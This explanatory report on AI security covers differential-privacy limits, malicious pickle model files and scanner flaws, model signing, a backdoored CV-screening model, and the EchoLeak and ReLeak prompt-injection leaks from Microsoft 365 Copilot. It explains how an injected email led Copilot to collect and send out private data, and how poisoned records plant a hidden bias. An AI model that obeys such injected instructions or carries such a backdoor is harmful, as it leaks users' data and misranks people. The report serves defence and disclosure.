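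VaultGemma protects sequences, because web text seldom has a clear owner. Its developers sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately. If a passage appears in two sequences, the inequality applies twice, which raises ε from 2 to 4 and the attacker's limit from 7.4% to 54.6%. With three copies the limit is 99.8%, so the proof guarantees practically no protection. The memorisation test is some evidence that VaultGemma doesn't leak such passages, but it doesn't prove this.

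### NIST's guidelines

In March 2025, NIST published the final version of Special Publication 800-226, its guidelines to help buyers judge a vendor's claims about differential privacy. The publication calls differential privacy "a relatively mature technology" but says that a lack of standards makes it harder to use.

In the draft, Near and Darais describe the guarantee as a pyramid, with ε and the unit of privacy at the top. Below them come the correctness of the algorithm and the security of the system, and at the bottom are questions such as whom the data owner trusts. A weakness lower down can undo everything above it. They warn about several mistakes:

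- **Choosing a large ε.** Values up to 1 give strong protection in most cases, but many real deployments have used values up to 20. At that level the proof rules out almost nothing, although an actual attack may still fail.
- **Comparing ε without δ.** The same guarantee can appear as ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻², or as ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. A vendor could make its product look more private by quoting the first pair.
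- **Choosing a large δ.** A program that picks one of n people at random and publishes their record in full can satisfy the definition if δ is greater than 1/n.
- **Publishing other results from the same data.** Noise in one release does nothing for an exact figure in another.

VaultGemma shows why a buyer should also ask how the developer obtained the numbers. Its training data contained roughly 13 billion sequences, so its δ is slightly above 1/n. A δ that large would, by itself, permit a program that leaks one whole sequence. VaultGemma avoids this failure because its training adds noise at every step and never publishes a sequence outright.

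### When the code breaks the guarantee

The proof applies to the mathematical procedure, and a programming error can break it without making the model behave oddly. *Are We There Yet?* (2021) shows that the way computers store numbers can cause such a failure. The proof assumes noise that can take any value, but a computer rounds every number to one of a limited set. Some noisy results are then possible with one dataset but impossible with another, so an attacker who sees such a result can tell which of the two produced it. The attack worked on differentially private training, revealing whether a batch contained a particular record.

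Engineers had proposed restricting the noise to whole steps as a remedy. *Are We There Yet?* describes a second attack, in which an attacker measures how long a program takes to generate this kind of noise. That time may reveal something about the noise, and so about the value it was hiding.

Near and Darais compare writing this code to writing cryptography, and advise developers to use well-tested libraries. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes one such library, JAX-Privacy, as including tools for clipping, noise, accounting and auditing. An auditor can test the claimed privacy limit by running membership inference attacks, though a failed attack would not prove that the limit holds. If an attack reliably identified 20% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members, a claim of ε = 2 would have to be wrong.

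Engineers can fix a faulty noise generator like any other program, but a model already trained with it stays faulty. The company has to train a new model, and if it has published the old parameters, it can't take them back.

### What remains exposed

The guarantee covers only data used in private training. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that a company that privately fine-tunes an ordinary model protects its own records but not the text the model was originally trained on. A hospital might accept that, because its duty is mainly to its patients. It would still need ordinary security for the original records, since a thief could steal the database without attacking the model.

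Differential privacy, by design, lets a model learn facts that many records share. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma has essentially not learned a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many. If forty applicants mention the same manager's dismissal in their cover letters, a hiring model may learn about it, even though differential privacy protects each letter individually. It also permits conclusions about a person that follow from other people's data.

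Private training also limits how much a single poisoned record can influence the model, but this limit weakens with every record the attacker adds. For two hundred invented applicants at ε = 2, the factor in the inequality is e⁴⁰⁰, which is too large for the inequality to meaningfully limit their combined influence.

Private training does not prevent model copying. A competitor could send the hiring company's tool 100,000 invented CVs, record the scores and train its own model to reproduce them. This works because the tool's ability comes from patterns across many applicants, which private training is meant to preserve. The copy reveals no more about individual applicants than the original does, because its only information about them comes from the original's outputs. The company could limit queries or show ranks instead of exact scores, but customers need some output, and a competitor can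 collect it over time.

Differential privacy doesn't protect the system prompt either, because developers add it after training. If an applicant gets the model to repeat its scoring instructions, the noise added during training won't hide them. Nor will it hide CVs that the tool looks up while it runs.

If someone steals the model's parameters, the guarantee for the training records still holds, because the proof assumes that the attacker has the parameters. But the thief gets a working model that the company may have spent years developing. To prevent that, the company has to protect the parameter file with access controls and encryption, as it would any other valuable file.

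## Scanning and signing model files

Access controls and encryption protect a model file that a company already has, but the company may have downloaded that file from a public site where anyone can upload one. Engineers can handle this risk much as they would for other software, by scanning the file for malicious code, checking who published it and listing what went into it. These methods transfer well to AI, but they don't show how a model will behave.

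### How loading a model can run code

A model in a computer's memory consists of Python objects, including large tables of parameters. To share it, a developer has to save those objects as a file. Many developers use pickle, a format built into Python. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, adopted pickle in 2018, according to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025).

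A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows one by one to rebuild saved objects. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies three kinds of instruction that matter for security: those that import a function, those that call it, and those that alter an existing object. A harmless file might import a function that builds a table and call it with the model's parameters. A malicious file can import a function that runs operating-system commands and call it with any command the attacker chooses. The command runs as soon as someone loads the file, before the model has processed any input. On the hiring company's server, it could send the applicant database to a stranger.

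PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* cites an incident in which a ByteDance intern attacked a large training cluster, partly by putting malicious code in saved copies of models.

Safer formats exist, but pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. All were less than about a year old and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found at least one pickle-based model file in 929 of the repositories (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

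### Why a list of forbidden calls is incomplete

A model scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and checks the names of the functions they import. A scanner with a denylist raises an alarm if a name is on its list of dangerous functions, while one with an allowlist raises an alarm unless the name is on its list of safe functions. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has both lists and leaves users to judge functions on neither. Liu and colleagues point out that users often lack the expertise to judge them.

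A denylist of dangerous Python functions is hard to complete. Few functions are obviously dangerous, but many harmless-looking ones call a dangerous one internally, and a file that imports one of these doesn't contain the dangerous function's name. Liu and colleagues found 133 functions that an attacker could exploit. The best of the four scanners they tested missed 89% of them.

A scanner can also fail to find the instructions. AI libraries accept models in many kinds of archive and compressed file, and the scanner has to unpack each one exactly as the library would. Liu and colleagues found 22 ways in which five common libraries load pickle data, and existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely.

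Allowlists block any function not on the list, but harmless models need many different functions, and libraries keep adding new ones. Qin and colleagues cite a test in which PickleBall, a loader that permits only approved functions, blocked 51 of 252 harmless models.

### Flaws in the scanners

Scanners are ordinary programs, so their flaws get CVE numbers and their maintainers can publish corrected versions. These are some of the flaws from 2025 and 2026:

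| Vulnerability | Scanner | Problem | Versions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-10155 | PickleScan | Misjudged the type of some files that PyTorch loaded correctly | Before 0.0.31 |
| CVE-2025-10156 | PickleScan | Stopped with an error on some files that PyTorch still loaded | Before 0.0.31 |
| CVE-2025-10157 | PickleScan | Matched forbidden names too narrowly | Before 0.0.31 |
| CVE-2026-22609 | Fickling | Left several dangerous modules off its list | Before 0.1.7 |
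| CVE-2026-3490 | PickleScan | Allowed a function that can fetch any forbidden one | Before 1.0.4 |
| CVE-2026-56315 | PickleScan | Left at least seven standard modules off its list | Before 1.0.4 |
| CVE-2026-14534 | Fickling | Left three more standard modules off its list | Up to 0.1.10 |

The security company JFrog found the three flaws from 2025, all rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. According to its *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025), JFrog reported the flaws on 29 June and the maintainers fixed them on 2 September, about nine weeks later. JFrog advises companies to reject any model whose scan fails, which would have stopped files that relied on the error in CVE-2025-10156.

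OSV's *CVE-2026-3490* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives that flaw the maximum severity rating of 10.0. One missing entry had made the rest of PickleScan's denylist useless. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 1.0.4, which also closed the gaps described in *CVE-2026-56315* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. But OSV's *PYSEC-2026-456* (2026) warns that other functions might bypass the denylist in the same way, and suggests switching to an allowlist.

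Fickling had a similar problem. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22609* (2026) describes dangerous modules missing from the tool's blocklist in January. By July, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2149* (2026) had reported three more. Allowlists can have bugs too. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2150* (2026) describes an error that affected Fickling's allowlist check.

Engineers can fix each of these flaws with an ordinary patch, which is far easier than fixing a weakness in a model. However, a denylist covers only the functions someone has thought to add. *Picklescan Mmaitre314 Picklescan*, from stack.watch, counts 15 PickleScan vulnerabilities published in 2026 by late June, compared with 7 in all of 2025. Several of the 15 were older flaws that the maintainers had already fixed.

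### Misses and false alarms

Qin and colleagues compared scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious model files. They also tested DITTO, a scanner of their own.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files wrongly flagged | Malicious files missed | Average time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 seconds |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 seconds |
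| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 seconds |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 seconds |

The error rates count only files that a scanner could read. Seven malicious files that used loading paths found by Liu and colleagues were unreadable to all three older scanners, so they don't count as misses. PickleScan's score of zero also comes from tests on a fixed collection of attacks, and an attacker could look for a function missing from PickleScan's current list.

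False alarms are a serious problem for a company that checks many models. Out of 1,000 harmless files, PickleScan would flag about 287 and Fickling about 995. Staff who have to investigate that many warnings may start to ignore them. In the survey of popular repositories, Qin and colleagues found nothing malicious in the 21 files that Hugging Face's scan had labelled "unsafe".

DITTO raises fewer false alarms because it examines what a file does with a function. It follows the pickle instructions, replacing every risky step with a placeholder, and keeps only the steps connected to something suspicious. In one malicious file, this reduced 258 steps to two. A language model then judges whether the remaining steps are a normal part of loading a model.

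DITTO's accuracy depends on which language model does the judging. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, but with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. An attacker could also put text in the file to make the language model judge the code harmless. DITTO caught such an attack in a preliminary test, but one test is weak evidence because adaptive prompt injections have beaten other defences.

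### Files that hold only numbers

A company can avoid most of this by refusing pickle files and using safetensors, an alternative format that Hugging Face released in 2022. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) explains that a safetensors file has a header listing the name and data type of each table of parameters, followed by the numbers themselves. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so loading the file can't run an attacker's code.

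Like a parameterised database query, the safetensors format is designed to treat untrusted content as data rather than code, but the program that reads the file could still have a bug. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, the format limits headers to 100 MB so that a malformed file can't use up the computer's memory. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* describes an outside security audit but acknowledges that no audit can prove the absence of flaws.

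The main drawback is reduced flexibility, because a safetensors file holds a model's parameters but not its architecture. The program that loads the file has to get code for the architecture from somewhere else. A well-known library supplies that code for common types of model. If the publisher supplies it instead, the company has to review it like any other untrusted program.

PyTorch offers a compromise for people who still have pickle files. Its default loader now calls only functions on an allowlist, so ordinary parameter files still load but many other functions can't run. Some unusual models won't load this way, so their users may be tempted to turn off the protection.

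In April 2026, safetensors moved to the PyTorch Foundation. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the risk from pickle seemed acceptable when machine learning was a smaller field.

### Signing a model

A safe format doesn't show whether someone has replaced the model with another one. For this, publishers can use a digital signature, as software companies do for their updates. The Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF, has a specification for signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented in June 2025. The process works roughly as follows:

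1. The publisher calculates a hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes.
2. The publisher lists each file and its hash in a document called a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a secret key.
4. The user calculates the hashes again, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

If an attacker changes a single parameter in a signed file, the file's hash no longer matches the one in the signed manifest. The attacker can't sign a new manifest in the publisher's name without the publisher's key, even if they know exactly how the check works. However, the user has to know whose signature to expect.

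Some large publishers already sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has worked with Google's Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically when authors upload them.

A signature on a model file offers protection only if it is checked. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that companies still have to set up this check by hand where they download models for use. Red Hat supplies a tool that checks signatures before a model starts, but the tool covers only the programs an administrator has labelled.

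Many publishers sign a model's parameters but not its template, a text file that arranges the instructions and the user's input before the model processes them. An attacker could add a line to the template telling the CV model to favour graduates of one college, and the signature on the parameters would still be valid. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that signing and checking the whole bundle would stop the attack it describes, but that publishers rarely do this on open model sites.

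The company can also make the publisher's signature useless by changing the model. Developers often quantise a language model, rounding its parameters so that it needs less memory, and this creates a new file that the publisher never signed. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) is about this difference between the signed file and the one in use. The company can sign the new file itself, but that signature shows only that the file hasn't changed since the company signed it.

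### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, so that when someone finds a flaw in a component, a company can look up which of its products use that component. The main formats are SPDX, an ISO standard, and CycloneDX, standardised as ECMA-424. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) says that these lists don't capture everything that matters in an AI system. A bill of materials for AI therefore adds items such as training datasets, the base model and known limitations.

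The formats for AI bills of materials are ready, but much of the information that belongs in them is missing. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an OWASP tool to generate CycloneDX documents for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool collects the information each publisher has provided and scores its completeness out of 100.

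The average score was 54.3, and the best was 68.7. These scores overstate how complete the documents were, because every document got 20 points for basic fields such as a serial number. The section on the model's data, limitations and intended use was only 19.5% complete on average. About 73% of the documents named a licence, but only 39% named a dataset.

The researchers generated the bills of materials themselves, so the scores show how much information publishers provide, not how many publishers issue one. The scores also measure only whether a field has an entry, so a publisher who names the wrong dataset gets the same credit as one who names the right one.

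### A backdoored CV model that passes every check

Suppose the hiring company wants a language model that another firm has adapted to read CVs by training it on an archive of 100,000 past applications. As in the earlier example, someone had planted 200 fake applications in the archive, so the model favours anyone who lists a certain obscure certificate.

The firm doesn't know this. It saves the model in safetensors, signs every file and publishes a full bill of materials. The hiring company checks all three:

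| Check | What a pass establishes | Why the backdoored model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean scan | The scanner found no dangerous code in the file | The backdoor is in the parameters, which are only numbers |
| Valid signature | The files are the ones the publisher signed | The publisher signed the model after the backdoor was already in it |
| Complete bill of materials | The publisher has listed the datasets and other components | The list names the archive but not the invented records in it |

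The model will still move a dishonest applicant up the ranking, even though every check has worked as intended. The file can't run code, nobody has altered it since the firm signed it, and the list of datasets is accurate.

The checks are still useful to the company. The scan and the safe format protect its servers, and the signature would reveal whether anyone had swapped the model on the download site. If the company later discovers the invented applicants, the bill of materials will help it find every product that depends on that archive. It could then withdraw the model, though it would still need a clean replacement.

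A hash can also link a model file to its test results. The company could test the model on thousands of CVs, record the file's hash with the results, and set its servers to refuse any file with a different hash. It would then know that the model in use is the one it tested. But if none of the test CVs listed the certificate, a backdoored model could pass the tests and the servers would accept it.

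Malicious code and tampering remain a problem mostly because too few people use safetensors and signatures. These defences take little effort to use, engineers can verify that they work, and attackers gain little from knowing about them. But they don't reveal hidden behaviour. Even if every publisher used a safe format and every customer checked signatures, the hiring company would still have to look for the backdoor in the parameters, where current scanners can miss it.

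## EchoLeak: reporting, rating and repairing a flaw in an AI assistant

The flaws in PickleScan and Fickling were errors in ordinary code, so the maintainers could fix them and publish a new version. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, was harder to handle because it lay partly in ordinary code and partly in a language model. Microsoft repaired it before any known attack, but in 2026 researchers found three more leaks that began the same way.

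### From discovery to repair

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails, chats and files. To exploit EchoLeak, an attacker would send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee asked Copilot a work question, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send confidential information to the attacker. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

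Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the events from public accounts, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives the dates of the official record:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, reports the flaw to Microsoft |
| April | Microsoft makes partial repairs and reserves a CVE number |
| May | Microsoft completes the repair on its own servers |
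| 11 June | Microsoft publishes CVE-2025-32711, and Aim Labs publishes its research |

Reddy and Gujral report that over 10,000 businesses were using Copilot by mid-2024. Its default settings left users exposed, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer.

The attack needed five weaknesses in a row:

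| Weakness | Where it was |
|---|---|
| A filter for injected instructions missed an email worded as a request to its human reader | Detection model |
| Copilot followed the email's instructions and collected private data | Language model |
| A filter that removes outside links missed one way of writing them | Ordinary software |
| The chat window loaded images automatically | Ordinary software |
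| The list of trusted addresses included a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses | Ordinary software |

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. These attacks all need a system that combines private data, an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Removing any of the three stops the theft, so engineers can repair such a system without changing the model.

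Reddy and Gujral assessed eight possible defences and expected four to stop the zero-click leak. Three restrict which outside addresses the system can contact, and the fourth requires a person's approval. All four work outside the language model. The assessment was theoretical, because Reddy and Gujral did not reproduce the attack.

### Three more leaks in 2026

Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, describes three new zero-click leaks from Copilot. They came from the team that had found EchoLeak, which now belongs to Cato Networks. Each attack starts with an unread email, as before, but the data leaves by a different route. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, gives the details:

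| Route out | CVE number | Repaired in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code that Copilot ran got round a block on network access | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September |
| Microsoft's background software processed a file Copilot had saved with data in a link | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November |
| Microsoft's Bing service fetched an image whose address contained data | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November |

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so each repair took between 4 and 16 weeks. The EchoLeak repair took about four months. Microsoft again finished the repairs before publication, and Cato knows of no victims.

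The handling was good, but the product still had the same underlying weakness. Microsoft's defences against injected instructions stopped none of the three attacks. The Bing route resembles the last step of EchoLeak, in which a trusted Microsoft service fetched an address for the attacker. Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells AI security products, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the three working attacks support it.

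Other researchers have found similar leaks. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one in which the victim had to click a link. Microsoft fixed it in July 2024. The Next Web reports that Microsoft took from August 2025 to January 2026 to patch another, called Reprompt, in the personal version of Copilot.

### Reproducing the flaw

An engineer who receives a vulnerability report usually starts by repeating the attack. In ordinary software, one attempt is often sufficient to reproduce the flaw, but a language model can respond differently to the same text. Copilot also may not retrieve the malicious email unless the user's question is related to it.

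Suppose an attack works 5% of the time. An engineer who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing only failures (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36) and might wrongly reject the report. The engineer would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A useful report therefore has to include the attack text, the number of attempts, the user's question and the other material in the mailbox.

Copilot also runs only on Microsoft's servers, so once the company had changed it, outsiders could not run the old version to compare. By contrast, anyone can install an old version of PickleScan and confirm that an attack worked before the patch.

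### Counting vulnerabilities

The CVE system normally gives separate numbers to flaws that can be fixed independently. EchoLeak got one number, although it depended on several weaknesses that Microsoft could have fixed separately. The 2026 leaks shared one weakness in the model but got three numbers, one for each route by which data could leave. Both decisions are defensible, since the EchoLeak number identifies a complete attack and the later numbers identify separate repairs.

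The CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0* explains that many of the organisations that assign CVE numbers are suppliers. Microsoft, for example, numbers flaws in its own products. A product's CVE count is therefore a poor guide to how many ways an attacker can manipulate its model. A vendor that treated prompt injection as one permanent flaw would list far fewer CVEs than one that gave each attack route its own number.

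The flaw was also hard to classify. According to Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the record first classed EchoLeak as CWE-77, the category for command injection. GCVE's copy of the record, updated in February 2026, uses CWE-74, which covers injection of any kind.

### Scoring the severity

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, but the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System calculates a score from a few judgements about the attack. For a simple attack over a network that needs no account and exposes a lot of confidential data, version 3.1 gives these results:

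| Further judgements | Score |
|---|---|
| The victim has to do something, and the harm stays within one security boundary | 6.5 |
| The victim does nothing, and the harm stays within one security boundary | 7.5 |
| The victim does nothing, and the harm crosses a boundary | 8.6 |
| As above, and the attacker can also alter some information | 9.3 |

Microsoft's published ratings for EchoLeak match the last row, while the NVD's score matches the second. The gap therefore depends partly on whether a model crosses a security boundary when it reads an outsider's email and then searches internal files. In conventional software, the boundary might be between a web page and the computer displaying it. The boundary is less clear in Copilot because it handles the email and the files in a single run of text.

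Scorers disagreed again in June 2026 over SearchLeak, a Copilot flaw that let an attacker steal data if the victim clicked a link. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Microsoft counted the click and scored the flaw 6.5, while the NVD did not and scored it 7.5. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft also labelled it critical. In the scoring system, "critical" means a score of 9.0 or above, so the label must come from a separate judgement.

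The harm also depends on the tools and data connected to the model. An injected instruction can do little harm through an assistant that reads only the staff handbook, but much more through one that reads payroll files and sends email. Customers can adjust a standard score for their own setup, but to do so they need to know what their assistant can access.

OWASP is developing a scoring system for AI agents that takes more of this into account. The system adjusts a conventional score for ten risk factors. AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) lists autonomy, tool use and unpredictable behaviour among the considerations. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026), and OWASP had expected to publish version 1.0 that year.

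The new system should help a company compare a read-only assistant with one that can act. But it may not make scores more consistent, because scorers can disagree about each added factor. OWASP also warns that ordinal scales rank risks without measuring how far apart they are, so a score of 8 does not mean twice the risk of a 4.

### Proving that the repair works

Microsoft could test the ordinary software in the EchoLeak chain with standard methods. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips outside content of embedded images and of the kind of link that got past its filter. An engineer can write a test for each removal and run it after every update.

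Testing whether the model still follows instructions in emails is harder. If the original email fails in all 59 attempts after the repair, the engineer can be 95% confident that its success rate is below 5%. But this applies only to that email, and an attacker can send a reworded one. A company can add each reported attack to its permanent tests, as Reddy and Gujral recommend, and pay people to look for new wordings. They would find some, though the retest by Nasr and colleagues suggests that determined attackers would find others.

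The 2026 leaks also show the limits of a narrow repair. Closing one route protects against any attack that depends on it, however the attack is worded. But Copilot could also create files and run code, and each ability gave attackers another possible route. A vendor therefore has to repeat its tests when it adds a feature, even if the model hasn't changed.

### Telling users what is safe

Unlike the record of the PostgreSQL flaw, the EchoLeak record gives no version for an administrator to check. Lutra Security's copy has only a dash in place of the version number. The GCVE copy has a tag for services that run only on the supplier's servers.

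Customers of such services often have nothing to install. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, an advisory for another Copilot flaw, states that customers need to take no action. This is convenient and protects customers who would otherwise put off an update. But they have to trust the vendor that the flaw is fixed, and they may not know when a later change to the model affects the repair.

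News coverage can add to the confusion. The web headline for *Hackers turn Microsoft 365 Copilot into a one-click data theft tool* (Fadilpašić, 2026) told readers to "patch now", even though The Hacker News had reported a day earlier that Microsoft had already dealt with the flaw.

A company that runs its own copy of a model has more control, because it can keep using the old file until it has tested the repaired one.

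### Adapting the disclosure process

CVE's rules do not exclude AI or cloud services, but they leave room for disagreement over which AI flaws should get a number. A working group formed in August 2024 has been trying to clarify this. According to the security company Zafran, the group's early view was that text that does nothing more than get past a detector should generally not get a number, but an injection that exposes personal data could.

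CVE Board minutes describe the group's guidance as a draft playbook covering prompt injection and unsafe model files. The group found that most problems arise in applications rather than models, which fits EchoLeak well. But a hidden sentence in a CV that improves the candidate's ranking exposes no data, so the CV tool's provider would have less guidance to work from.

CVE's staff and volunteers must also handle the many flaws that AI tools now find in ordinary software. More than 700 people registered for a forum on the subject in July 2026, according to the CVE Program (2026), and participants described more duplicate reports, false positives and invented findings. One speaker, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys, wanted records to show how vulnerabilities combine into an attack. That would help with cases like EchoLeak, but participants reached no clear consensus on broader changes.

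*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting process that covers more than security flaws. It calls for standard report forms, disclosure programmes that legally protect researchers who act in good faith, and a way to pass a report to every company it concerns. The last proposal is particularly relevant to prompt injection, because text that works on one product may work on others. The paper does not oblige companies to adopt these measures.

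Companies that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, have had similar trouble deciding what counts. OpenAI excluded jailbreaks when it launched its bounty programme in 2023, whereas Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in 2024 for jailbreaks that worked across many topics. A bounty encourages researchers to report attacks privately, but engineers still have to find a fix.

The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm and near misses. Its entry based on Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025) can help a company learn what has gone wrong elsewhere, but it does not replace a vulnerability record, which an administrator can match to a product.

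### Legal duties to report

Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to ENISA and a national response team. They must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. They must also report severe security incidents and inform affected users. The reporting duty covers products already on the market, but a service offered only through a website may fall outside the law.

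A vulnerability counts as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. Microsoft made all three 2026 repairs after the reporting duty began. But even if the law covers Copilot, research demonstrations alone would not trigger a report.

A successful injection by a thief would probably count as exploiting a vulnerability under the Act. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and this covers a model that follows instructions in an email. Even if every language model has this weakness, a product that lets the model send files to strangers can reasonably be called flawed, because its manufacturer chose to allow that.

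The CV tool is a less certain case. Suppose an applicant hides an instruction in a CV and rises from fortieth place to third. The applicant has manipulated the system without the employer's permission, but may not count as a "malicious actor" under the law. It is also unclear whether the company would have to report again if another applicant used different words. A single report might be enough if all such attacks exploit one vulnerability, so the way vulnerabilities are counted has legal consequences.

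The company would also need evidence that the instruction changed the ranking. It might get this only by scoring the CV again without the hidden text, and if it never checks, it may have nothing to report. Data theft can also be hard to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's research agent in which the stolen data left from OpenAI's servers. Customers' own monitoring might have missed this, so the lack of known victims is weaker evidence that there were none than it would be for an attack on customers' computers.

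The AI Act's reporting duty depends on harm rather than on whether a flaw was exploited. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property or breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Providers usually have 15 days to report, but only 10 for a death and 2 for a widespread breach or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This duty will matter for hiring tools from December 2027.

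An injection that exposed thousands of applicants' files could count as a serious incident if it breached their data-protection rights. An injection that raised one applicant's ranking probably would not, even if another applicant lost an interview as a result. EchoLeak would probably fall outside Article 73 because a general office assistant is not normally a high-risk system.

### Whether the existing process is enough

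Some security specialists think AI flaws need little special treatment. At the July 2026 forum, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security described CVE as a naming system, and by that standard it worked for EchoLeak. Researchers reported the flaw privately, Microsoft repaired it, and everyone could then refer to it by one number. Scorers also disagree about flaws in ordinary software, and researchers often combine several such flaws into one attack.

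This view is convincing for attacks that need a route out of the system, because engineers can close the route and test the repair. It is less convincing for the CV tool, where the harm is a wrong score and there may be no route to close. The provider can assign the problem an identifying number and publish an advisory, but it cannot give customers a version that stops every hidden sentence from changing a ranking.

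## Control catalogues from NIST, ETSI and ISO

Many security teams use a control catalogue, a long list of measures such as access rules, backups and tests, to decide which protections a system needs before anyone finds a flaw. Three standards bodies outside the AI Act process have extended such lists to AI: NIST in the United States; ETSI, a European body that started in telecommunications; and ISO, which writes international standards jointly with IEC. Their work helps companies protect AI models with conventional security measures, but is of little use for judging whether an AI-specific defence works.

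### Catalogues, baselines and overlays

NIST's main catalogue is SP 800-53, which US federal agencies must use and many companies adopt voluntarily. Each control has a code, such as AC-06 for least privilege, followed by a requirement and a discussion of how to apply it. Some requirements have blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities. Few organisations need every control, so NIST also publishes baselines, which are sets of controls for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact.

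An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system, and can add controls, fill in blanks and extend the discussion. NIST published a concept paper for AI overlays in August 2025 and still plans to cover the same five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project got its present name in October 2026 because an executive order told US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

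The most detailed text so far is an outline that NIST (2026) prepared for a January workshop. It covers predictive AI and gives two examples. In one, a model reads sensor data and orders maintenance before machines break down. In the other, a model screens CVs, predicts which candidates will succeed, and learns from later interviews and hires. The hiring company's tool does something close to this, but it is built on a large language model, so the company would also need the overlay for generative AI, which comes later in the series.

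NIST builds each overlay in three steps:

1. Match the attacks in its own attack taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53.
2. Work out which controls the organisation should already have, on the assumption that it follows the moderate baseline.
3. Adapt the selected controls to the example.

### One control before and after

Control RA-05 covers vulnerability monitoring and scanning. In the original, the organisation chooses how often to scan, or scans at random under a process it defines. In the AI version, NIST specifies scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or the pipeline that feeds it, and at intervals based on a risk assessment. NIST also adds a paragraph asking organisations to adapt their scanning to machine-learning frameworks, specialised libraries that change often, and model files.

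For the hiring company, the change would add a scan at the yearly retraining. The scan might find an outdated library with a known flaw, or a pickle file that runs code. But NIST doesn't name a scanner or specify what it has to catch. If the model favours applicants who list a certain obscure certificate, the company could scan on all three occasions, find nothing and still meet the control.

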